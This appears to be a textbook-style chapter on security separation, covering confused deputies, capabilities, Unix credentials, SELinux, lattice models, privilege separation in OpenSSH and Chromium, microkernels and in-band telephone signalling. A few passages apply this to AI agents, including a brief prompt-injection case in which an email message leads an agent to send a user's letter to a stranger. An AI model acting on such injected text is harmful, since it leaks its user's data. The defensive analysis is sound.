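The first and last requests come from the same program, running for the same user, and concern the same file. A rule based only on those facts must allow both or refuse both, but one should succeed and the other should fail. To distinguish them, the rule must also depend on whose authority each of the compiler's requests is meant to use.

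Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", which meant stating which of its two authorities a request relied on. A request to open BILL on the user's authority then failed, as it should. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. The rules for opening a file were already growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

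### Capabilities

A capability both names an object and grants access to it, so a program that uses one also specifies which authority it is using. In Hardy's solution, the compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT, which it uses to write statistics. Each user who runs the compiler supplies another capability, which it uses to write debugging output. The user has no capability for STAT or for BILL, which holds the billing records, and cannot forge one, so the user cannot make the compiler write debugging output over either file. This gives the correct result in all four columns of the table.

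The output number in the write() call works in a similar way. On Unix-like systems, the kernel keeps a table of open files for each process, and the number is a position in that table. If Bob's shell opens the output file and then starts the compiler, the kernel checks whether Bob has the authority to open that file, and the compiler receives it already open. The number keeps referring to the same file even if Bob changes what the name refers to, which prevents the race over file names. But Unix programs can still open files by name with all the authority they have, so a programmer can easily repeat Tymshare's mistake.

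Hardy thought that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms ended up with more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. This makes capabilities hard to adopt, since existing programs expect to open files by name. He and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage, but he reports that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, a capability system.

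Capabilities also make some administrative work harder. An access control list shows who may use a file, and an administrator can delete a name from it. With capabilities, the holders keep the rights themselves, so finding everyone who can use a file may mean searching the whole system, and withdrawing a right requires an extra mechanism.

The deputy also has to use the right capability for each job. If a bug makes the compiler write debugging output through its capability for STAT, the system will allow it. Hardy calls the Trojan horse a companion problem. A program normally runs with all of its user's authority, which a malicious program can abuse. Passing the compiler only the files it needs limits the damage, but a malicious compiler can still ruin those files. A capability also doesn't restrict why its holder uses it, so an AI agent with a legitimate capability to send email can still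 become a confused deputy if a message it reads leads it to send Bob's letter to a stranger.

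## How operating systems label users, programs and files

The kernel uses each process's security context to determine whose files the process may open. This record, whose contents Linux programmers call credentials, is more detailed than the processor's privilege level. The privilege level can't distinguish Bob's programs from Alice's because both run at level 3.

A process can use a system call to request a change to this record. As Howells explains in *Credentials in Linux*, the kernel then copies the record, alters the copy, checks the result and switches the process to the new version. A process can request changes only to its own credentials.

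### User IDs

On Unix-like systems, the main credential is a number, the user ID. The administrator's account, root, has user ID 0, and Bob's might be 1000. Each file carries its owner's user ID, a group ID and a set of permission bits. The bits determine separately whether the owner, the group and everybody else can read, write or execute the file. If Bob's letter has the permissions rw-------, a process with user ID 1000 can read and write it, but other users' processes cannot. Root is an exception, because the kernel normally lets its processes read and write any file.

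When Bob logs in, a program running as root checks his password, changes its user ID to his, 1000, and starts his shell. A new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, as the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains, so every program Bob starts from the shell also runs as user 1000. His word processor can therefore read his email and delete his photographs. The kernel cannot distinguish a file Bob wanted to open from one the program opened without his asking, because both requests come with the same ID.

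Android avoids much of this problem by giving each app its own Linux user ID. The kernel then separates two apps on Bob's phone much as it separates Bob's programs from Alice's on a shared computer. To read his contacts, an app has to send a request to a system service, which checks whether Bob has given the app permission.

### Programs that run with their owner's ID

Some tasks need more authority than the user has. Bob should be able to change his own password, but on Linux the scrambled passwords are in a file called /etc/shadow, which only root can write to. Ritchie's *Protection of data file contents* (1979), a patent by one of the designers of Unix, describes a solution: an extra bit on a program file. If this set-user-ID bit is 1, the program runs with the ID of the file's owner. The password-changing program belongs to root and has the bit set, so its IDs differ from those of Bob's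 shell:

| | Bob's shell | Password program started by Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real user ID | 1000 | 1000 |
| Effective user ID | 1000 | 0 |
| Saved user ID | 1000 | 0 |

The effective ID determines what the process may do. The real ID still shows who started it, which the program uses to decide whose password to change. The saved ID lets the program switch its effective ID to 1000 and back to 0.

This switch resembles the one Tymshare added to its compiler. A carefully written program sets its effective ID to 1000 before opening any file that Bob has named. If the programmer forgets, the program opens the file with root's authority and becomes a confused deputy. Unless the program makes this switch, it keeps root's effective ID until it ends or runs another set-user-ID program, according to *On the Security of UNIX*. A bug in an unrelated part of the program can therefore also give an attacker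 root's authority.

Linux has a partial defence for files that are already open. The kernel attaches the opener's credentials to each open file, and Howells says later access checks should use those credentials, because a more privileged process may now hold the file.

Linux also divides root's authority into parts, such as the right to use low-numbered network ports, and can grant each part to a process separately. The kernel's programmers call these parts capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they do not refer to specific objects.

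### Discretionary and mandatory control

Bob can change the permissions on his letter. Saltzer and Schroeder call a control on an object discretionary if the object's creator may change that control. Discretionary control lets people share files without asking an administrator, but any program running as Bob can change the permissions too.

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example with three users. Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but does not want Harry to see it. Harry gives Dick a good text editor that contains hidden code. When Dick uses the editor, the hidden code copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Dick is allowed to read the original and owns the copy, so both steps are within his rights, although he did not intend to copy or share the file.

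Under mandatory control, an administrator sets system-wide rules that file owners cannot change. The kernel allows an access only if it satisfies both these rules and the discretionary ones. SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that the US National Security Agency originally developed, is a widely used example.

### A web server and the password file

SELinux gives every process and file a label called a security context. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* lists its four fields: user, role, type and an optional level. A web server typically has the context system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0.

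- **User** (system_u): an SELinux identity for system processes, separate from the Unix user ID. It limits which roles and levels the process may have.
- **Role** (system_r): this limits which types the process may have.
- **Type** (httpd_t): the category that most rules refer to. Packt's *Labeling all resources and objects* puts the share of rules that concern only a pair of types at over 99 percent.
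- **Level** (s0): a sensitivity level, here the lowest, to which an administrator can add categories. CentOS, a version of Linux, uses categories to keep virtual machines and containers apart, but its users rarely use sensitivity levels.

An attacker who has taken over a web server that runs as root might try to make it read /etc/shadow, which has the type shadow_t.

1. The server asks the kernel to open the file for reading.
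2. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions. The server's effective user ID is 0, so the request passes. If the server had been running as an ordinary user, the kernel would have refused here without consulting the SELinux rules.
3. SELinux looks for a rule that allows a process of type httpd_t to read a file of type shadow_t.
4. The policy contains no such rule. As Red Hat explains, SELinux by default refuses any access that no rule allows, so the server gets the error "Permission denied".

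Root's usual exemption does not help, because the rule in step 3 depends on the type, not the user ID. Packt's *SELinux System Administration* gives an example from a system with a suitably strict policy, where the kernel refuses to let a user logged in as root read /etc/shadow or change its permissions.

The attacker still has whatever access the web server needs for its normal work, such as reading the website's files. Incorrect labels can also block legitimate work. In an example from Linuxtopia's *sealert Messages*, SELinux stopped a web server from using a file in its own web directory because the file had the type for a file-sharing service.

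The default policy concentrates on system services, so most people do not notice SELinux. Bob's own programs usually run with few SELinux restrictions, and an editor like Harry's could still copy Bob's files.

### Bell–LaPadula and secrecy

A type policy lists the permitted combinations individually. Military systems needed a general rule for documents and people at ordered levels, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model of such systems at MITRE, a US research organisation. In the form Sandhu uses, the model has two mandatory rules, where *L* is the secrecy level of a process *p* or an object *o*:

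- **No read up:** *p* may read *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≤ *L*(*p*).
- **No write down:** *p* may write to *o* only if *L*(*p*) ≤ *L*(*o*).

The second rule deals with Harry's editor. Suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearance, Harry has only Unclassified clearance, and Tom's file is Secret. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, it can read the file, but any copy it makes must be Secret or higher, so Harry cannot read it. At the Unclassified level, the editor cannot read the file. The rules would not help if Harry also had Secret clearance, because they control only flows between levels.

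The "no write down" rule applies to programs, not people. Under the model, a person with Secret clearance is trusted to keep secrets out of an Unclassified document, but must log in at the Unclassified level to write one.

The editor could still leak information without writing to a file. Running at the Secret level, it might use a lot of memory to signal a 1 and release it to signal a 0, while an Unclassified program monitors how much memory is free. Sandhu says such covert channels can carry several million bits per second if the system's designers have not tried to limit them. A stricter requirement, noninterference, also prohibits these signals.

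### Biba and integrity

Bell–LaPadula does not protect data from corruption, because its rules allow an Unclassified program to overwrite a Secret file that it cannot read. Some systems prevent this by letting a process write only at its own level.

Biba proposed a model for integrity, which means protection against improper changes. High-integrity data is data that the system trusts, and a stranger's email would have low integrity. The rules run in the opposite direction, with *I* for the integrity level:

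- **No read down:** *p* may read *o* only if *I*(*p*) ≤ *I*(*o*).
- **No write up:** *p* may write to *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*p*).

The "no read down" rule keeps untrusted data from influencing trusted decisions. The "no write up" rule supports it by preventing untrusted programs from altering the data that trusted programs read.

The mail program that carries out any line beginning with "run" could not open a stranger's message if it ran with high integrity. It therefore has to run with low integrity to be useful, and the "no write up" rule then stops it from changing the list of accounts. The stranger may still take control of the mail program, but cannot use it to delete an account.

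A system can apply both models, but it needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity. With a single label for both, a process could read and write only at its own level, so no information could move between levels.

Windows uses part of Biba's model. It gives processes and files an integrity level, usually low, medium, high or system. Bob's programs normally run at medium, but a browser may use low for the code that handles web pages. By default, Windows stops that code from changing Bob's documents, even though the code runs under his account. But Windows does not enforce Biba's "no read down" rule, so a medium-level program can open a low-level file and act on its contents.

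### Denning's lattice

A single ranking of levels cannot represent all kinds of secrecy. Salary information is neither more nor less secret than medical information, and someone with access to one may have no right to the other. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave a general structure that covers both ranked levels and unranked categories like these.

The model has a finite set of labels and a relation →, where *A* → *B* means that information labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. If *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C* must hold, because otherwise a program could carry out a forbidden transfer as two permitted ones. Any two labels have a join, written *A* ⊔ *B*, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. A set of labels with these properties and a lowest label, used for public information, forms a lattice.

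A value computed from several sources takes the join of their labels. If *b* receives a value computed from *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the flow is secure only if

*L*(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*a*ₙ) → *L*(*b*).

A small lattice from Sandhu's article has four labels: {} for public information, {salary}, {medical} and {salary, medical}. Information may flow from one label to another if the second contains everything in the first, and the join of two labels is their union. Information labelled {salary} or {medical} may flow to {salary, medical}, but it may not flow between {salary} and {medical}.

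Now let a program work out Bob's sick pay from three values:

| Value | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal pay given for sick days | 80% | {} |
| Bob's daily pay | £120 | {salary} |
| Bob's sick days | 3 | {medical} |

The result is 0.8 × 120 × 3 = £288, and its label is {} ⊔ {salary} ⊔ {medical} = {salary, medical}. If the program tries to write £288 to a payslip file labelled {salary}, the system blocks the write, because {salary, medical} may not flow to {salary}.

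The refusal prevents Alice, the payroll clerk, from working out how long Bob was ill. She knows his daily pay and the 80% rule, so she could divide £288 by £96 and learn that he was ill for three days.

The number of possible labels doubles with each new category. Sandhu cites a military lattice whose four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but the system used only 21 of them.

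The same structure can also represent integrity if "untrusted" is one of the categories. A value computed from the payroll file and a stranger's email then has "untrusted" in its label, however little the email contributed.

### Label creep

A system can keep a file's label fixed or let it rise with the file's contents. Fixed labels lead to refusals, as with the payslip, while rising labels let the work continue but tend to spread.

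Suppose Bob's word processor opens a salary letter and then a medical note. The process now has the label {salary, medical}. If Bob uses it to correct a spelling mistake in a public price list, the price list gets that label too, and so does the next program to read it. Through this spread, called label creep, most files eventually get the highest label, and people without full clearance cannot read even the harmless ones.

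Labels spread because the system does not track how a program uses the data it reads. Sandhu's article recommends the worst-case assumption that anything a process has read may affect anything it writes. Denning describes systems in which a file's label never falls, even when a program replaces all of its contents.

Raising a file's label can itself reveal information. If a file becomes Secret, users with lower clearance can no longer see it, and a malicious program could use the disappearance as a signal. Denning also thought that most users need fixed labels, because otherwise an Unclassified user could gain Top Secret clearance just by reading a Top Secret file.

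Labelling each variable instead of each process slows the creep. The word processor could keep the price list's text separate from the medical note's, and save the price list with the label {}. But the system then has to detect information flows that involve no copying. For example, a program might set a public variable called "review" to "no", then change it to "yes" if Bob has had more than ten sick days. If Bob has had three, the program never makes the change, and a system that updates labels only when a variable changes leaves "review" with the label {}. Anyone who reads "no" learns that Bob has had ten sick days or fewer.

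Denning calls this an implicit flow. In her solution, the compiler finds every variable that a condition could affect and adds instructions that raise its label, whether or not the program changes the variable. Fixed process labels do not have this problem, because a process that can read medical data cannot write to any public variable.

### Declassification and endorsement

Applying the lattice strictly would prevent the company from putting Bob's sick pay on his payslip. Real systems therefore let some trusted programs make exceptions by lowering the secrecy of data (declassification) or raising its integrity (endorsement).

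A declassifying program might read data labelled {salary, medical} and release one result as {salary}. The result could be each person's sick pay, which would let Alice work out how many days Bob was ill, or only the department's monthly total, which normally reveals much less. The lattice does not determine which release is acceptable, so someone has to decide and then check that the program releases nothing else. A later volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) allowed "trustworthy subjects" to ignore the rule against writing down, but only after someone had shown that they would not leak information in the way the rule was meant to prevent.

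Endorsement needs an exception to the "no read down" rule, because the endorsing program has to read untrusted data to check it. For example, the program might take the number of sick days from an emailed form, accept only a whole number from 0 to 31, and mark the number as trusted. A stranger who forges the form can choose one of 32 values but cannot send a command to the payroll program. The check does not show that the number is true, so a forged claim for three days would pass.

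Programs that declassify or endorse data are part of the trusted computing base, and designers try to keep them few and small. Free text is much harder to endorse than a number because a simple check cannot rule out a harmful effect on the reader. This difficulty matters for AI agents that label their data this way.

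## How a program is split into trusted and untrusted parts

A server that lets people log in over a network needs root's authority for a few steps, such as reading the hashed passwords and starting a shell under the right user ID. Most of its code does other work, such as decrypting, decompressing and parsing whatever a stranger sends. If all this code runs in one process with root's authority, a bug anywhere in it can give the stranger control of the machine. To apply privilege separation to a single program, programmers divide it into parts with different authority, so that an attacker who takes over one part gains only that part's authority.

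Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the server in OpenSSH, a free program for remote login. The server still needs root's authority after a user logs in, because it must prove its identity with a secret key each time the two sides renew their encryption keys, and it may have to open a new terminal at any moment. Restricting the whole server from outside would do little to protect it. The operating system cannot detect whether a user has logged in, so its rules would have to allow everything a logged-in user might need.

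### A login, step by step

For each connection, the server starts a monitor process that keeps root privileges. The monitor starts a child process to handle all the network traffic. Before the child reads anything, it gives up its access to files by making an empty directory the root of its file system, and switches to a user ID that nothing else uses. The child keeps a link to the monitor for sending requests.

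Suppose that Bob logs in with a password:

1. The child agrees on encryption keys with Bob's machine. For this it needs some numbers from a file it cannot open and a signature that proves the server's identity. It requests both from the monitor, which signs the data but never reveals the secret key.
2. The child sends Bob's user name. The monitor checks that he may log in, and remembers the name.
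3. The child passes on the password. The monitor checks it and replies that the login has succeeded.
4. The child hands over the state of the connection, including the encryption keys and any unprocessed data, and exits.
5. The monitor starts a second child, which switches to Bob's user ID, loads the saved state and continues the session.
6. The second child requests a terminal, which only root can create. The monitor creates one and passes it over already open.

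The replacement in steps 4 and 5 is necessary because Unix has no portable way for a process without root privileges to take on another user's identity. The second child unpacks the saved data itself, so an attacker who corrupts the data cannot use it to harm the monitor.

The monitor also keeps a table of the requests it will accept at each stage. At first it accepts only the two in step 1, once each. It then accepts only a user name, and after that only attempts to log in. If the child sends anything else, the monitor shuts down. An attacker who takes over the first child therefore cannot ask for a terminal. The attacker also cannot fake a successful login, because the monitor itself checks whether the login succeeded.

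### What the split achieved in OpenSSH

Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code that now ran without special privilege and 8,391 that still needed it, including the libraries that OpenSSH uses. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra authority. This rough estimate may be too low if parsing code has more than its share of bugs. The split required changing about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000 new ones.

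The design would have limited the damage from five known flaws. Three could let someone gain root's authority without logging in: an overflow in a function that processed network packets, a bug in the zlib compression library and a bug in one of the login methods. The other two let a logged-in user become root. The zlib bug is a good argument for splitting programs, because inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it. The programmers built the split before some of the flaws were discovered, so they could not have designed it around those flaws.

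On the test laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it, and a 10-megabyte transfer took 1.994 seconds with it and 1.989 without. Both differences are within the measurement error. Separation adds little time because the two processes exchange only short requests, while most of the data goes straight through the child process.

An attacker who controls the first child can still use up the machine's resources, open network connections from it, or look for a bug in the operating system's kernel. In their analysis, Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel has no such bug.

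OpenSSH's developers have since divided the server further. *Splitting sshd*, a 2024 announcement, set the goal of moving all the privileged code into a separate program from the unprivileged code. In 2025, OpenSSH moved the code that handles logins into its own program. Separate programs can have different memory layouts, whereas a child process that starts as a copy of its parent has the same code at the same addresses. An attacker who discovers an address in one of those copies therefore knows it in the other.

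### Chromium's renderer and browser process

A web browser has the same problem on a larger scale, because it runs complicated code on pages from strangers and also needs access to the user's files. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes the 2008 design of the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built. A process called the renderer parses pages, decodes images and runs scripts. The browser process, which has the user's authority, manages windows, files, saved passwords and network connections.

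The renderer runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. On Windows, the renderer's credentials failed almost every access check, so it had to go through the browser process to reach a file. Other settings limited its ability to start new processes or use the clipboard. However, a hijacked renderer could still read many USB sticks, because their file system had no access control lists, and plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default.

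The browser process can grant the renderer a small part of its authority, as it does for uploads. When Bob wants to put a photograph on a website, the browser process displays the list of files and gives the renderer permission to upload only the one he chooses. A hijacked renderer could send the photograph to the wrong website, but it could not upload his other files.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined the flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, they judged that 38 (70%) would have been in Chromium's renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage, and 11 in the browser process. They could not place the other five. They worked for Google at the time, and the estimate depends on their judgment of where other browsers' flaws would have fallen in Chromium. They warned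 that a single entry in Firefox's records often covered 20 or 30 bugs.

Chromium's developers got a more direct test after building the sandbox, when they learned of a flaw that let a malicious XML document make the renderer fetch any address and include the contents in the page. When they tried this with a file on the user's disk, the browser process blocked the request. It allowed requests for pages on other websites, because the design trusted each renderer with content from any website.

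### A separate process for each website

The 2008 design protected Bob's files but not his online accounts. A hijacked renderer could obtain every password saved in the browser and every website's cookies, which keep users logged in. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome closed most of this gap by limiting each renderer to one site, such as all the pages under example.com. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the advertisement gets a different renderer.

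The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to. If the news site's renderer requests the bank's cookies, the browser process refuses, even if the message is labeled as coming from the bank. It can also terminate the renderer, because a correctly working renderer would not make such a request. As in Lampson's message system, the sender cannot choose the identity that the recipient relies on. Separate processes also help against Spectre, an attack that lets a script read other data in its own process without exploiting a browser bug.

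Web pages can load images and scripts from other sites, so a malicious page could request a user's bank statement as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the malicious page's renderer. Chrome's network code therefore withholds another site's data from the renderer if it can confirm that the data is in one of three formats that often carry private information. It checks the start of the data as well as the label, because many sites label their scripts wrongly. Relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, compared with less than 1% under the actual rule. To keep existing sites working, Chrome lets through data whose format it cannot confirm, so some private data may still reach the renderer.

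In measurements from Chrome users in October 2018, the median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and the browser's total memory use rose by 9–13%. The time before a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25%. But one page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory when it was the only page open, although pages from the same site can often share renderers when a user has several tabs open.

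Site Isolation also took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code, far more than OpenSSH's split. Even simple functions, such as searching for a word on a page, had relied on the whole page being in one process. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists the feature as on by default for all sites on desktop computers from Chrome 67, but on Android only for sites that users log into, from Chrome 77.

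### When a split helps

The privileged part should accept only a few kinds of request, and each should grant much less power than the privileged part has. OpenSSH's monitor signs data for the unprivileged child process but doesn't give it the secret key. If it did, an attacker who briefly hijacked the child could impersonate the server for as long as the key stayed in use. A request to open any file would be worse, because it would give the child root's access to files.

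Some old operating systems cannot pass an open terminal between processes, and the 2003 paper noted that OpenSSH's split has to end at login on these systems. In October 2026, OpenSSH reported that where creating a terminal also required root, the process serving a logged-in user therefore kept root's authority and could use it to get around limits on that user, such as the ban on low-numbered network ports. The developers plan to stop supporting these systems and have disabled two features on them.

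The privileged part must also check each message as if an attacker had written it. Of the 11 flaws that Barth and colleagues assigned to the browser process, eight arose because a browser passed poorly checked values to the operating system. Moving more code into the sandbox would probably not have prevented these, because some privileged process has to make the system call. Site isolation has had similar failures. Reis and colleagues fixed a bug in which the browser process mishandled one kind of web address and let an attacker's page share a victim site's renderer. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* reports fixes for other ways around the checks, including one in the feature that handles payments. In July 2026, OpenSSH introduced stricter checks on the connection data that its processes pass to one another.

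Even a well-checked message is dangerous if the privileged part has to interpret complicated data inside it. When Chromium displays a website's icon, the browser process downloads the image file and sends it to a renderer to decode. The renderer returns a plain grid of pixels, which the browser process copies to the screen. If the browser process decoded the file itself, a bug in the decoder could give an attacker all of Bob's authority. Some AI agents follow the same pattern, with one part reading untrusted text and another holding the authority to act.

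Neither program follows this rule completely. Chromium's browser process still parsed the headers of web responses and decompressed their contents, because moving that work would have made the browser slower and more complicated. OpenSSH's monitor has to examine public keys and signatures from strangers, and almost half of the privileged code in the 2003 count came from a cryptographic library. In August 2026, OpenSSH reduced this exposure by checking whether a key's type is allowed before parsing the key.

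Splitting a program cannot correct a wrong decision by the privileged part. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a flaw from November that let strangers log in to some Linux systems without a valid password. On these systems, accounts that should never accept a password have an asterisk in place of a scrambled password. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure* (2026) explains that a library function for scrambling passwords returned an asterisk when it rejected a password as too long. The two asterisks matched, so the server accepted the login. The check itself gave the wrong answer, so an attacker did not need to hijack any process. The library was part of the trusted computing base, although OpenSSH's developers had not written it.

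### Splitting the kernel

An operating system's kernel can be divided in the same way. In Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code all run at level 0, so a bug in any of them can expose the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only basic functions at level 0, such as managing memory and passing messages, and runs the rest as separate processes with limited authority. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts Linux at 26 million lines of code and the microkernel seL4 at about 9,000. Because seL4 is so small, its developers were able to prove mathematically that its code meets its specification.

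Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux flaws that the standard scoring system rated critical as of late 2017. They asked how each would affect a security-critical application if the same functions ran on top of seL4. Two authors classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information, which left 112:

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
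|---|---|---|
| Removes the threat to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the attacker to disabling a service | 19 | 17% |
| Limits the damage, but some data can still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices, where a malicious network packet could overwrite kernel memory. Running the driver as a separate process would have limited the damage to the driver's own memory. This design would not have helped with a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver, because that driver needed access to a shared connection through which an attacker could replace the phone's start-up software and take control before the kernel started.

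The study's main result is that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but this includes the 43 that could still expose or corrupt data. The 40% that the design would remove completely is a more cautious measure of the benefit. Both figures depend on a hypothetical system with all of Linux's functions, and on an application that encrypts and signs the data it stores or sends, which most existing applications do not do consistently. Heiser also helped develop seL4.

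Microkernels had a reputation for being slow, because a request to a separate service crosses between user mode and the kernel four times instead of twice. Biggs and colleagues put the time for a message and its reply at 500–800 processor cycles on the family of microkernels that includes seL4. That is less than a microsecond, a tiny fraction of the time a typical service takes to do its work.

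## How networks and databases keep commands apart from data

OpenSSH's monitor and its child process run on one machine, so the kernel carries their messages and keeps other processes off the link. Messages between machines often share a line with whatever users send. If the receiving equipment takes commands from that line, a user can send commands too. The American long-distance telephone network had this flaw for decades.

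### Switching tones on the voice line

To connect a long-distance call, the caller's exchange had to send the number to a distant exchange over a trunk, a line between two exchanges. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, explain that these signals had nearly always travelled on the same channel as the conversation, an arrangement called in-band signalling. On many trunks, a steady tone of 2,600 hertz (Hz) meant the line was idle, and pairs of tones represented the digits of the number.

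The exchange responded to the tones regardless of who made them. Radiolab's *Long Distance* tells the story of Joe Engressia, a blind seven-year-old who heard a high-pitched tone on the family telephone in the mid-1950s and started whistling along. A whistle at 2,600 Hz could cut off a long-distance call. Other people later used the tone to avoid paying for calls, often with an electronic tone generator called a blue box:

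1. The caller dialled a toll-free number in another city, and the local exchange connected the call over a trunk.
2. The caller played 2,600 Hz into the handset. The distant exchange treated this as the signal that the caller had hung up, and ended the call.
3. The caller stopped the tone. The distant exchange treated this as the start of a new call and waited for a number.
4. The caller played the tones for a different number, and the distant exchange connected the new call.

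The local exchange did not detect the change. It checked for a hang-up by measuring the current in the caller's own line, and the handset was still off the hook. Its billing records therefore showed one call to a toll-free number.

A filter in the signalling equipment ignored 2,600 Hz sound unless it was much stronger than the other sounds on the line. This kept music and speech from ending calls by accident, but it could not stop someone who played a pure 2,600 Hz tone.

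### A separate signalling network

In May 1976, the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, began moving the signals to a separate network. Data links between the exchanges' computers carried the commands, and the trunks carried only voices. With this out-of-band signalling, a caller who whistled at 2,600 Hz could not issue a command, and the other person simply heard the whistle.

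Fraud was only one reason for the change. Ritchie and Menard also complained that a call over several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, that the tones could convey too few kinds of signal, and that every voice channel needed expensive equipment at both ends. In a companion article, Dahlbom and Ryan describe an earlier system between New York and Philadelphia that put the signals for 30 trunks on one telegraph circuit. Trials began in 1922, but few other routes had enough trunks to justify the cost. Separate signalling became practical on a large scale once computers controlled the exchanges.

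The new network kept callers out, but its members still trusted one another. Its successors now link more than a thousand mobile operators, which use them to find travelling customers' phones and deliver calls and texts. In April 2026, Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* described how surveillance companies appear to have exploited this trust. The older protocol, SS7, cannot verify who sent a message. The sender fills in the source address, so anyone with network access can pose as a legitimate operator and ask where a phone is.

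Access is also easier to get than the design assumed. Operators have leased their signalling addresses to other companies, and firms that provide text messaging or roaming services have their own connections. Citizen Lab traced a campaign in November 2024 that used several operators' identities to track a company executive. A relay, not the sender, records where a message entered the network, so investigators can check for such deception by comparing that record with the route the supposed sender has published.

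In another campaign, attackers sent a text message with hidden commands meant to make the phone's SIM card reveal the phone's location. The message was a form of in-band control, although operators had moved their signalling to a separate network long before.

Diameter, the protocol for 4G and most 5G roaming, supports encryption and authentication between operators, but Citizen Lab found that operators had largely left these protections unused. Regulators have tried to limit access instead. The UK regulator Ofcom banned new leases of signalling addresses and applied the ban to existing leases from 22 April 2026. In the US, the privacy group EPIC obtained through a lawsuit a 2022 report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, the report warned that international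 connections could give attackers "trusted" access to American networks.

### Management networks and VLAN tags

Data networks have a similar problem, because the routers and switches that carry users' traffic also accept commands from administrators. If a router accepts those commands from any connection, a stranger on the internet can try to log in to it or exploit a bug in its login program.

In December 2024, after Chinese-linked hackers broke into major telecommunications companies, six agencies in four countries, including CISA, issued *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*. The guidance recommends managing devices over a physically separate network and having them accept administrative commands only from that network. It also recommends preventing devices on the management network from managing one another, so that an attacker who takes over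 one router cannot use it to log in to the next, a second barrier that the telephone signalling network lacks.

A switch can divide one physical network into several virtual local area networks (VLANs), because separate cables for every group of users would be expensive. When a switch sends a frame (a unit of data on a local network) to another switch, it usually adds a tag containing the frame's VLAN number. The second switch uses this tag to determine where the frame may go.

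The tag is useful for security only if users cannot choose it. Suppose Bob's computer is on VLAN 10 and the payroll server is on VLAN 20. The switch assigns Bob's traffic to VLAN 10 based on the socket his cable is plugged into. If his computer sends a frame already tagged for VLAN 20, the switch should drop it. Cisco's documentation for one switch, quoted in a reply to Giuseppe (2009) on the company's user forum, describes this behaviour. But a reply to Peter (2011) on the same forum says that some older switches accepted a tag for any VLAN defined on the switch, which would have let Bob put his traffic on VLAN 20.

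A subtler attack uses two tags. Switches often send frames from one VLAN, called the native VLAN, to each other without a tag. If Bob is on VLAN 10 and it is the native VLAN, he can send a frame with a tag for VLAN 10 followed by one for VLAN 20. The first switch may accept the outer tag because it matches Bob's VLAN, then remove it before passing the frame on. The second switch then reads the remaining tag and delivers the frame to VLAN 20. Switches can prevent this by dropping all tagged frames from users' sockets. Reserving the native VLAN for links between switches, as Giuseppe advises, also prevents it.

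VLANs depend on every switch being configured correctly. CISA therefore treats them as one of several layers of separation, and recommends physically separating management traffic.

### Addresses and port numbers that the sender chooses

Some early network services relied on information that the sender supplied. The Unix program rsh let users run commands on another machine without a password. The receiving machine checked that the request came from an address on its list of trusted machines and from a port below 1024. On Unix, only root could send from those ports, so a low port number was supposed to show that a trusted program had vouched for the user's identity.

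This worked only while trustworthy administrators controlled every machine on the network. Anyone who owns a computer can be root on it and use any port. The sender can also write any source address in a packet. Replies go to the real owner of that address, so the attacker normally cannot see them. But many systems numbered their connections predictably, so an attacker could guess the number in the reply and continue the conversation without seeing it.

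Attackers could also use source routing, an internet feature that let the sender specify a packet's path. An attacker could send packets under a trusted machine's address and have the replies return through their own computer. CISA advises engineers to disable this feature.

### Why networks depend on cryptography

Two computers on a network have no shared kernel to identify the sender of a message. Each runs software its owner chose, and messages may pass through strangers' equipment. The receiver gets only bits, and anyone could have sent the same bits unless producing them required a secret.

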